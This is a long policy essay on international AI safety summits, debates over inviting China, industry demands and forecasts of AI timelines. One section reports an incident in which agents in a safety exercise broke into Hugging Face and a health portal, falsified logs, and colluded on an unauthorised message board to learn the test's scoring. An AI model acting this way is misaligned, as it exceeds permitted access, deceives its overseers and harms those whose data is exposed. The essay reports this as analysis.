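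A government can also discuss shared dangers with another without endorsing its conduct. The United States negotiated nuclear limits with Soviet leaders whose prison camps it condemned, and achieved more than it would have by waiting for them to become democrats. A host can keep criticising a guest's abuses, but British ministers who had just persuaded China to come were unlikely to spoil the occasion by dwelling on them. This temptation to stay silent seems to be the most realistic drawback of the invitation.

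Bob Seely, who supported the invitation, was also worried about repression. He told Forrest and Devlin that rulers might use AI to predict dissent, and he expected open and closed societies to compete for influence over countries in the middle, such as India and states in the Middle East and South America. If he is right, Britain had to weigh the respectability China might gain at a British summit against the influence it might gain elsewhere. China has since founded its own AI organisation with 28 other members. It would probably have done so whether or not Britain invited it, because it wanted influence among developing countries. China would still have had an audience if Western meetings had excluded it.

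### What might leak

Jonathan Berry told City A.M. that the summit would cover safety and not innovation. That assurance was good enough for an event at which ministers gave speeches, because explaining why bioweapons are dangerous would not help a Chinese laboratory build a better model.

Berry's distinction fails in technical work, because a method that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too, and so belongs in both of his categories. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly, came partly from research on AI safety. It later helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. Better ways of keeping an AI agent on its task would reduce the risk of accidents and also make the agent a better commercial product.

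A more practical approach is to ask what a rival could do with a particular piece of information. A warning that an agent has escaped from a test and is attacking hospitals has to describe the attack, but not how the developers trained the model. Telling a rival in general terms that models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test reveals little, since researchers have published on it. Sharing a working test for cyberattack skills reveals much more, and sharing the model's parameters reveals nearly everything.

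There are also easier ways to steal technology than attending talks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a scale of five security levels from the think tank RAND. No AI company at the time had reached the third level, so none could be expected to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone a leading state's hackers. If that was right, a Chinese intelligence officer in 2023 would have done better to attack a company's servers than to attend a session at Bletchley. Companies may have improved their security since, but a government worried about Chinese access to its technology should probably spend more effort on protecting laboratories than on vetting conference agendas.

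Leaks may be the main obstacle to a standing channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that the US-China incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If either government used a warning to find weak points in the other's systems, the other might stop sending warnings.

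### Slowing down the leader

The remaining objection is that the United States could lose its lead because of the talks. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" is a short version of it. By this reasoning, a few months' advantage is too valuable to risk on an agreement that might hold back American companies more than Chinese ones.

Talking does not slow anyone down. Commitments can, but it depends on which ones. Suppose an American company will reach some dangerous level of capability in January and a Chinese company will reach it in July:

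| Agreement | American company | Chinese company | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January | July | 6 months |
| Three months of extra testing for the American company only | April | July | 3 months |
| Three months of extra testing for both | April | October | 6 months |
| Both stop just below that level | Stops in January | Stops in July | None |

The example simplifies by assuming that nobody learns from anybody else. It still shows that an equal delay can preserve a lead, while an equal ceiling erases it because the leader has to stop while the follower catches up. Supporters of strict limits may think the loss of the lead is justified, but they should not tell the leader that it would lose nothing.

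If China cheated on the agreement to delay, the result would be the same as if only the American company had promised to delay. The objection about slowing down therefore depends heavily on the one about compliance. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposed a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and thought it could work without trust between the two countries. Each side would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained.

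Beijing shares Washington's suspicion. The Korea Times reported in October 2026 that Beijing saw calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up in order to "feel the risks" that worried their American counterparts. A leader fears that limits will let its rival catch up, while a follower fears that they will keep it behind permanently. Both fears make a general slowdown hard to negotiate, but they apply much less to measures that would not delay either side.

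Trump's own officials seem to accept this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times. He could say this because keeping a person involved in major military operations does not limit how capable American models become. The objection is therefore weak against an incident channel, though it is strong against a cap on training.

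The safety argument for an American lead also has some tension in it. A lead gives the country in front time to be careful, but only if it is willing to use some of that time for testing. If the United States is unwilling to take that time, its lead may protect it from China but won't reduce the risk of accidents with American AI.

### Allies first, or separate subjects

Starting with allies and bringing China in later might meet some of these objections. Belfield set out a detailed plan of this kind, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, beginning with a pilot project and gradually absorbing other projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Meanwhile, the network of AI safety institutes would grow into an international agency that monitors how well each country regulates frontier AI. Only countries that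 met its standards would be allowed to import the most advanced chips.

Leaving a reluctant China out at first would let the allies agree on demanding rules and test them on each other. China would have a reason to join later, because joining would give it chips. The World Trade Organization is a partial precedent, since China joined in 2001 under rules that other countries had mostly written. That weakens the argument that Beijing will only accept a framework it helped to create, though many governments have since complained about how China applied those rules.

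The first of the plan's two weaknesses is its reward, access to American chips. The plan relies on leading models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute, and Belfield acknowledged that better algorithms or new ways of spreading training across many sites would undermine it. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, because they were building their own. If Beijing prefers its own chips to better American ones, the offer may not persuade it to accept foreign inspectors.

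An allied agreement might also come too late. Belfield thought that building these institutions might take years or decades, whereas the strongest Chinese models trail the American ones by months. In the meantime, the agreement would do nothing about an accident in a Chinese laboratory. The United States also might not lead such a project, given its hostility to global governance of AI.

The alternative is to separate talks by subject. Britain and its allies could compare sensitive test results among themselves, while talks with China covered emergencies and dangers neither side wants, such as engineered diseases. Export controls would stay outside both sets of talks. This addresses the fear of leaks better than Berry's distinction, because the participants decide what to share one subject at a time. It also reduces the risk of dilution, because a weak agreement with China on one subject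 need not weaken an allied agreement on another. It would do little to satisfy people who object to any dealings with Beijing.

Both governments need some discipline to keep AI safety talks separate from their other disputes. Bill Drexel warns that China tends to put the wider rivalry ahead of shared problems, which is a reason to expect trouble. The early evidence is slightly better than he feared, since the new American chip restrictions of November 2026 did not stop Trump and Xi from discussing AI in the same week. But that was an easy test, because it was a single meeting that both leaders wanted. A harder test would be whether Beijing still answered the incident channel during a crisis over Taiwan.

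Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that the limited results of the September 2026 summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Even for the incident channel, Triolo told VOA, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. These steps require little trust, reveal few secrets, and can start before either government finishes negotiating with its allies.

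## What businesses asked the talks to put first

Hardly any of the business people whom journalists quoted around the Bletchley summit discussed whether China would keep its word. They mostly wanted different guests or a different agenda, and what they wanted depended a good deal on what their companies sold. They made four requests, often in the same breath:

- a seat at the summit for smaller firms;
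- attention to harms that AI was already causing;
- regulation that was light, or at least predictable;
- public support for the domestic AI industry.

Of the four requests, only the one for public support literally puts domestic industry first. A government could grant any one of them without the others. Britain, for example, could have invited fifty startups to discuss bioweapons, or excluded all startups and doubled their research funding. Acting on present harms, such as biased hiring software, would usually mean more regulation, which many founders did not want.

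### Who was in the room

Matt Clifford, a startup investor who led the planning for the AI Safety Summit, said in October 2023 that many startups and investors wanted to come. But he would limit the corporate guests to companies "building the most powerful models", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Clifford denied that he was shutting others out. By his account, he was inviting these companies partly so that governments could scrutinise them, because their systems might be dangerous.

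Britain did not shut out startups or open-source developers altogether. UKTN counted 34 technology companies on the final list, of which 16 were startups or fast-growing young firms, though mostly the older and larger ones. The UK government list also included several developers known for releasing open models, including Mistral, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI.

Small firms were missing from the talks. Alvarez Pineiro (2023), in *What do startups want from the AI Safety Summit?*, cited government figures showing that 88% of Britain's AI businesses had fewer than 50 employees. These firms made only 28% of the sector's economic contribution, so the figures could be used to argue for or against including them.

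### Startups and their investors

Hector Zenil, founder of the healthcare startup Oxford Immune Algorithmics, feared that big technology companies and generative AI would dominate the UK's AI summit. He wanted more academics and a wider range of businesses there, and a national strategy that covered every kind of AI model. Otherwise, he told The Next Web, people would see the week as an "expensive and misleading marketing exercise" (*Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues*, 2023). His company was not on the guest list, and rules written with chatbots in mind might not suit a healthcare firm.

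Victor Botev of Iris.ai also complained that smaller firms and open-source developers went unheard. His company is based in Oslo, so he was asking Britain to listen to small companies rather than to favour British industry.

The founders who spoke to Alvarez Pineiro in September 2023 had more specific requests, and none of their firms was on the final list either. Yan Zhang, chief operating officer of PolyAI, wanted a group of less well-funded companies to take part, because legislation tends to favour large ones. He also wanted governments to open up their data for training models. Rafie Faruq of Genie AI, a legal startup, asked for clearer copyright law and for public investment in talent, which large companies would otherwise hire. He wondered what problem the talk of regulation was meant to solve.

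James Clough of Robin AI gave the best reason for inviting startups. He said many people suspected that safety rules were a ploy for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. He argued that including startups would make capture less likely and weaken the suspicion, which could otherwise reduce support for important safety rules. Clough thought those rules should cover "only" serious risks. He wanted different guests at the summit, but his view of the agenda was closer to Sunak's than to that of critics who wanted it to cover more.

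Investors had a stake in the growth of the whole sector. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the European venture capital firm OpenOcean, expected the summit to focus on long-term risks and far less on building "a thriving AI ecosystem" today. She compared this to a startup worrying about its share price before raising its first funding. She also wanted more startups to take part, but inviting them would not have resolved her complaint about the agenda.

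Other critics cared more about present harms. Natalie Cramp, who ran the data company Profusion, feared that the summit would neglect mundane problems that could do a lot of damage right away. In City A.M.'s *AI*, Eigen Technologies founder Lewis Liu called the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm "doom mongering" that echoed OpenAI, and said the declaration neglected bias, intellectual property and governance. He also said startups feared that Big Tech would stifle open-source AI, which gives companies with little money something to build on.

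Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the British developer Stability AI, which was on the list, was much more optimistic. He told The Next Web that Britain had a once-in-a-generation chance to become an AI superpower.

### Companies that use AI

Many businesses were worried about models that make things up or leak confidential data, rather than about extinction or their seat at Bletchley. ITPro's *Can the UK's AI Safety Summit succeed?* contrasted these everyday concerns with Sunak's warnings about chemical weapons and self-replicating malware.

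The firms ITPro quoted mostly sell software or services to other businesses, and several wanted more rules. Stephen Ferrell of Ideagen, a compliance software company, called it "misguided" to suggest that regulation stifles innovation. He wanted a single set of international standards, strict enough to matter but not punitive. Greg Rivers of Kyndryl, an IT services company, wanted rules that worked the same way across markets. Asking for predictable regulation is different from asking for light regulation, because a company that operates in twenty countries may prefer one demanding rule to twenty mild ones.

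Britain had already largely granted the request for light regulation. Sunak had said he would not rush to regulate, and his government's white paper on AI had argued against putting its safety principles into law. But this left companies unsure what the rules would eventually be. In an open letter, Founders Forum Group, a network of business leaders, asked Sunak for clarity on regulation and for researchers to have access to data from the National Health Service and the companies register.

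Bernd Greifeneder, founder of the software company Dynatrace, thought that talking only about frontier models gave industry the wrong idea of how to use AI responsibly. He wanted leaders to discuss other types, such as the causal AI that Dynatrace sells, which models cause and effect. By contrast, Alex Hazell, a senior lawyer at the marketing data company Acxiom, said the "overarching focus" must be the most serious risks, including bioweapons and even human extinction. None of these four firms was at the summit, so the absent companies did not all want it to drop the distant risks.

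Smaller firms had some say before the summit. The UK government held 24 events with partners including Founders Forum and the trade body techUK. Its summary records a worry that complicated rules would favour technology giants, often foreign ones, over startups, and some participants' view that open-source AI could give Britain a competitive advantage. It also records that participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda. The summary is weak evidence of what businesses thought, because the organisers did not check for consensus and it could include a view that only one person held.

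### Large developers against each other

The loudest dispute about the agenda was between companies taking part in the summit. On 29 October, three days before it began, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture regulation of the industry. He told Max Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three prominent researchers who had warned about AI, that they were helping those who wanted to ban open AI research. He said it would be a catastrophe if they succeeded, because a few companies would then control AI.

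LeCun also joined the AI researcher Andrew Ng and about 150 others in signing a statement published by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The statement called open AI "an antidote, not a poison", according to OpenUK (2023), which named Oliver Dowden as a sympathiser. Dowden was deputy prime minister in the government that had put frontier risks on the agenda, a focus the signatories thought misguided.

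Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former UK deputy prime minister, was milder. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reported that he likened the alarm to past "moral panic" over video games and bicycles. But he called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour" and urged governments to prepare for AI interference in elections, according to The New Daily's *Meta warns AI could interfere with 2024 UK elections* (2023). In a post that DailyAI quoted, he said he hoped the delegates would spend their time on current problems such as detecting AI-generated content. Meta, which was at the summit, was therefore asking for much the same change of agenda as Cramp, who was not.

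All these companies had money at stake:

| Kind of business | Examples | On the attendee list? | Likely commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI firms | PolyAI, Genie AI, Robin AI, Oxford Immune Algorithmics | No | Low compliance costs; cheap data and open models |
| Venture capital | OpenOcean | No | Growth of the startups it funds |
| Business software and services | Kyndryl, Ideagen, Dynatrace | No | Uniform rules; customers confident enough to buy AI |
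| Developers releasing open models | Meta, Stability AI | Yes | Freedom to publish models |
| Developers keeping their best models closed | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Yes | Rules that open or smaller rivals would struggle to meet |

These interests are a reason to check each company's claims, but they do not refute them. If stricter rules would have helped OpenAI, looser ones would have helped Meta, so comparing motives does not show which company was right. UKTN's guest article *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) pointed out that people would have been glad if tobacco executives had been as open about the dangers of smoking. The analogy is fair up to a point, but tobacco companies could not have expected to use the warnings to keep out competitors.

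One of the summit's roundtables took a position between the two camps. According to the UK government (2023) summary, participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was not enough evidence to rule one out for future models. They also raised the possibility of restricting or even pausing some frontier development, which was far from what Meta wanted.

### Global Counsel's study

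Global Counsel, a firm that advises companies on politics and regulation, studied public and expert opinion from July to September 2023. It interviewed experts and opinion formers, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of Britain, the United States and Germany, and held a citizens' jury in Britain (Network Readiness Index, *Understanding Public Perception*, 2023).

On the eve of the summit, PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* reported what seem to be the results of the interviews. Political, business and academic figures in Britain and elsewhere were highly critical of the government for putting frontier AI and existential risk above near-term risks such as bias and misinformation. They also doubted that an international regulatory system would work, because the United States and the European Union differed so widely, and they dismissed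 the idea of a global regulator.

This is better evidence than a handful of press quotations, but it has limits. The 3,000 survey responses are not evidence for what the opinion formers said, and the published method omits the number of interviews. The researchers had also finished by the end of September, before the agenda changed in the run-up to the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome that the original plan had focused heavily on existential risk and biosecurity, and that the government had since added subjects such as misinformation. Some interviewees may have been criticising a plan that the government later broadened.

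The findings support the request to address present harms much more than the request to help domestic industry. Bias and misinformation are problems for the public, and tackling them would not necessarily help a British startup. The public also did not share many founders' wariness of regulation. People worried mainly about unemployment, misinformation and privacy. In Britain and Germany they typically trusted regulators with generative AI more than they trusted businesses, while Americans trusted businesses more.

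### Business people who brought up China

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was on the list, connected China to industrial competition most directly. On 2 November he congratulated Sunak on inviting China. He said the summit would be "pointless" without Chinese participation because the Chinese "would just jump into the lead and exceed us all", according to The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023). On this view, including China protects Western companies, since safety commitments would otherwise hold back only the firms that made them.

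Musk had business reasons to want good relations with Beijing, though that does not make his argument wrong. His car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai, and the South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak chat China, killer robots* (2023) describes his lavish reception in China that May.

Cindi Howson of the data company ThoughtSpot used similar reasoning to argue that everyone should keep developing AI rather than pause, though she did not name China. She told ITPro that if countries with better humanitarian records paused, one with a poor record would get further ahead. Musk shared her fear of losing the lead, but he wanted to bring the rival into the talks.

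Air Street Press, an investor's publication that opposed inviting China to the summit, complained that China was still breaking the market-opening promises it made to join the World Trade Organization, and that Chinese delegates used strong-arm tactics in the UN body that sets telecommunications standards. It also warned democracies against putting short-term economic gain ahead of security. Although it objected to China's trade practices, it did not ask the summit to put British industry first.

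Two guest articles in UKTN mentioned both China and the British technology industry. *Leaving out startups will undermine AI Safety Summit* listed China's "controversial participation" among the reasons the guest list had been unclear. *The case for collaborating with China on tech and AI* (2023) said that leaving out China, with 17% of the world's population, would have been "an extraordinary omission".

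Those who wanted more startups at Bletchley blamed the government and American technology giants for the startups' exclusion. None of them complained that Alibaba and Tencent had places while most British startups did not.

### The unions' and campaigners' letter

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations sent Sunak an open letter that also asked him to put present concerns first. Connected by Data, which campaigns on how companies and governments use data, coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and several international union federations, one of which represents 191 million workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

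The letter gave examples of people already suffering harm, such as workers fired by an algorithm and loan applicants unfairly profiled by postcode. It called for the people most exposed to such harms to have a real say in decisions. It also said that small businesses and artists "are being squeezed out" while a few big companies gained power, a complaint that Zhang or Liu could easily have made.

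But the campaigners did not want business to have a bigger say overall. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group objected that the government was letting companies that profit from AI set the agenda. Kate Bell of the TUC said AI's future should not be left to "tech bros" and politicians, and the first group probably includes most startup founders. If the unions won strict limits on firing by algorithm, a startup selling software for it would lose business. The startups and the unions agreed that the summit focused too much on remote risks, but they would have spent the time on different things.

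Attending the talks also did not guarantee influence over the agenda. City A.M. reported that AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, two of the campaign groups that attended, signed a joint statement urging governments to prioritize regulating established harms.

### From research credits to data centres

India's government put domestic investment at the centre of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that India's electronics minister expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology within two years. The conglomerate Reliance and its telecoms arm pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035. Spread evenly, those two pledges would come to only about $50 billion in the first two years, so the $200 billion probably includes a lot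 of money that companies plan to spend much later.

In 2023, founders asked for measures such as research tax credits and access to public data. In New Delhi, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, made a much broader case for domestic industry. He argued that every government, hospital and company running AI needs control of the "turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier could withdraw its service. Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells an alternative to American suppliers, but a hospital that cannot run without a foreign model is still at risk.

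The leading developers' promises in New Delhi also concerned the present: they agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in neglected languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control more urgently than ever, but that it "didn't make it to the official outcome". Some policymakers thought the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

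Some of the largest developers then began asking for restraint. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In his September essay, Amodei called for a global slowdown, for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and for the industry to coordinate its pace. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

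Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). In 2023 Clegg had compared fears about AI to a panic over bicycles. Zuckerberg accepted that a model could be too risky to release on schedule, but he wanted each company to decide that for itself.

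Both positions suited the companies that took them. A general slowdown harms a company near the front, as Anthropic was, less than one trying to catch up. But a slowdown would also have cost Anthropic revenue, and Meta lost time by delaying Muse, so neither company was simply asking for whatever would earn it the most in the short term.

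## Should local industry come before distant risks?

The industry-first objection deserves a stronger statement than anyone gave it in a press quotation.

One argument for putting local industry first is that no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and nobody can say when or whether one will. Few officials understand AI, and time they spend on hypothetical superweapons is time they can't spend helping startups that cannot get data or job applicants whom a biased program has turned down. The companies keenest to discuss catastrophe can also best afford to comply with any rules that follow. On this view, governments should use international talks to help their own companies and meet people's current needs, and return to catastrophic risks when there is evidence to work with.

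A person can accept this argument without thinking fears of extinction are silly. The argument requires only that the risks are far enough away that waiting would do little harm, and that attention is limited enough that discussing them would displace something more useful.

### How remote are the risks?

"Remote" can mean far off or unlikely. Forecasts published in 2026 mostly concern how far off certain AI abilities are, and they disagree by decades.

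The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI specialists, the general public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

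The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it did happen by then, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though combining medians this way is only approximate.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicts a narrower milestone that it calls an automated coder. This is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the group published in August, includes a simple way to estimate the date:

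1. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, thinks AI currently makes coding at the leading companies twice as fast. The gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, is therefore 1.
2. He thinks an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times, or a gain of 19.
3. If the gain doubles every five months, getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That would be the spring of 2028.

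The result depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody has measured well. In an internal survey at Anthropic, employees' estimates averaged four times, while a study by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, found between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives a period of nearly four years, ending in 2030.

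| Forecast | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as the survey defined it | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, as the survey defined it | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, if progress continues at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* | Automated coder | Mid-2027 |
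| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its most cautious stated odds | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

Part of the gap comes from the different milestones, since a system could write excellent software and still be a poor lawyer. The AI Futures figures also assume progress is as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

Some evidence suggests that the expert panel is too cautious. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes to its chart on 8 May, before the survey closed. But the other forecasters have changed their minds too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes how Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and then earlier again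 in 2026.

The objection is right that the timing of a disaster is speculative, since none of these forecasts gives a date for one. AGI might arrive in 2035 and do no great harm, and a much weaker model might help somebody make a pathogen before then. The objection's assumption that governments can wait is weaker, because even the slower forecast gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI within 13 years, and international institutions can take that long to build.

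Waiting for evidence can also do harm. Before the Bletchley summit, PoliticsHome quoted a warning from IPPR, a British think tank, that governments had failed to overhaul financial regulation until after the 2008 crisis. Early rules can target the wrong risks, as Ciaran Martin's example of the "Cyber Pearl Harbor" suggests, but that is a better reason to start with tests and warning systems, which officials can revise, than to do nothing.

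### The agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

METR's investigation of the first incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR thought the attackers mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring system worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did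 not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

This was loss of control on a small scale, so no one can still call the risk purely hypothetical, as they might have in 2023. The agents acted against their operators' intentions, and for three days OpenAI could not stop the attack because it did not know its agents were carrying it out. The falsified logs are especially worrying, because logs are one of the main ways operators find out what their agents have done.

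An AI system would pose an existential risk only if it kept running while people tried to shut it down and did damage from which humanity could never recover. These agents did neither. They depended on models that OpenAI could switch off, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. The damage was to computer systems and private data. According to METR, the agents were trying to do well in a test and had no larger goal. An attack by 70,000 such agents would be far more disruptive, but it would be existential only if people could not end it and rebuild.

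The incidents also make it harder to separate present needs from distant risks, as the objection does. A company already has a problem if agents have broken into the platform that holds its files, and so does a patient whose records are in a government portal. Research into why agents deceive their operators would help with both the small incidents that have happened and the large ones that might.

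### Does safety use up the attention that industry needs?

Greg Clark, a Conservative who chaired the House of Commons science committee in 2023, told PoliticsHome that global frontier risks should not distract the government from bias and misinformation at home. He wanted ministers to publish an analysis of the gaps in existing regulation. His worry was reasonable, because few people understand these systems well enough to test them, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a government can.

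Safety talks and support for local industry mostly need different people. An engineer who spends a month testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent cannot spend that month examining a hiring program for racial bias, but she would not otherwise have been designing a research tax credit. The startups that spoke up before Bletchley wanted tax relief, public data and clearer copyright law, which depend on finance ministries, health services and legislatures. Safety talks compete with those requests mainly for the attention of senior ministers, and a two-day summit takes little of that.

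Competition for attention between different risks is a more serious problem than competition between risks and local industry. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks. Campaigners against biased algorithms therefore have more reason than startups to complain about scarce attention.

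Ministers have claimed that safety and growth support each other. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, spoke to Parliament about the prosperity Britain hoped to get from AI and said that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks". That is an exaggeration, since companies were already making a lot of money from AI without having solved its risks. The weaker claim that safety helps growth is plausible, because a hospital is more likely to buy a system it can trust with patients' records.

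Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, made a similar argument after the Paris summit. In Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025), she said that Vice President JD Vance's "caricature of regulation" was out of touch with the businesses that would rely on AI. Domestic industry includes those businesses as well as the companies that make the models, and the businesses that rely on AI are likely to want more assurance than the model makers would choose to give.

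### What a state can do alone

Supporters of talks on frontier risks can reply that governments can support local industry on their own, so scarce diplomatic time should go to problems that need other countries' cooperation. A government can fund researchers, open its data and buy from local companies without anyone's permission, but it cannot by itself stop an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI agent in another country from crossing its border.

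This reply is weak because helping domestic industry often requires diplomacy too. Vance (2025), in *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, complained that European rules on online content and privacy burdened American companies, and asked for international rules that would encourage AI. An American president cannot repeal European law, so the United States has reason to negotiate. A startup that sells software in twenty countries has similar reasons to want its government to negotiate, as does the AI industry in a country that has to import all its chips.

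A state also has some protection against hazards that start abroad, but national defences work better against cyberattacks than against a new pathogen. The division of labour therefore makes most sense for biological dangers and loss of control.

The case for talks on distant risks also depends on what they achieve. If a summit produces only another vague declaration about catastrophic risk, the time would have been better spent on a trade agreement that opened one foreign market to British startups. The talks need to lead to something a government could not have done alone, such as shared tests or a reliable way for other countries to warn it.

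A small country with many AI users and no frontier developer is a hard case for both sides. Its banks, schools and hospitals might all depend on American or Chinese models. A rule on frontier training would apply to none of its companies, and a country of, say, two million people would have little influence over the countries where frontier developers are based. It could sensibly use its place at a summit to ask for cheaper computing, models that work well in its own language, and training for its officials. Brookings linked the summits' turn away from safety to this widespread desire to share in AI and a fear of being shut out.

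Most such countries could not build their own chips, data centres and frontier models even with generous subsidies. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, recommended "managed interdependence" instead. A government would work out where it depends on foreigners, find several suppliers, and use standards and public purchasing to keep their systems compatible. That would protect the country if one supplier withdrew, but not if every supplier's models had the same dangerous flaw.

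The imagined country is also badly exposed to mistakes made abroad. Australia is much bigger and richer, but it has no frontier developer either, and no rule for Australian AI companies would have stopped an OpenAI agent from getting into its health portal. Better security on the portal might have stopped the agent, but it would have protected only that system. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing does not guarantee that either would warn a third country.

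So a country like this has an interest in frontier safety even if it cannot contribute to the technical work. It needs prompt warnings, and test results it can use when choosing what to buy. In 2023 an EU official told PoliticsHome that tests should be developed collectively "because the reach of these models goes beyond our borders".

A country without frontier AI developers can leave distant risks to the larger powers only if those powers work on them. It would benefit from that work, since an American model that is safer for Americans is usually safer for its other users. But most countries have no frontier developers, and if all of them use a global summit to ask for access to AI, access will be the summit's main subject.

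Some of that help is available elsewhere. The American AI Exports Program offers foreign governments American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data within their borders. Other new initiatives provide volunteers to help put the technology to use and finance from bodies such as the Export-Import Bank. The United States is serving its own industry, but the small country can still get useful technology. It can therefore put adoption first in its own budget and trade negotiations, and still ask for warnings and test results at international safety talks.

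### Do safety rules favour the largest companies?

Vance told the Paris summit that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to The Post Millennial's *JD Vance lays out plan for American AI dominance at Paris summit*. He advised governments to be suspicious when very large companies asked for safety rules. People on the left had said similar things. In July 2023, Labour shadow minister Alex Davies-Jones worried that "the big players" would dictate regulations in their own favour.

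Peta Masters, a computer scientist, thought it was in leading AI developers' interests to exaggerate both what their products could do and how dangerous they were, so that governments would keep asking them for advice (King's College London, *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

The suspicion is healthy, but how much damage regulatory capture could do depends on who has to follow the rules. Vance's best example was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. He said that it brought smaller firms endless legal costs and that some had blocked European users. But that law covers companies of nearly every size, while a rule that applies only above a size threshold would exempt most startups.

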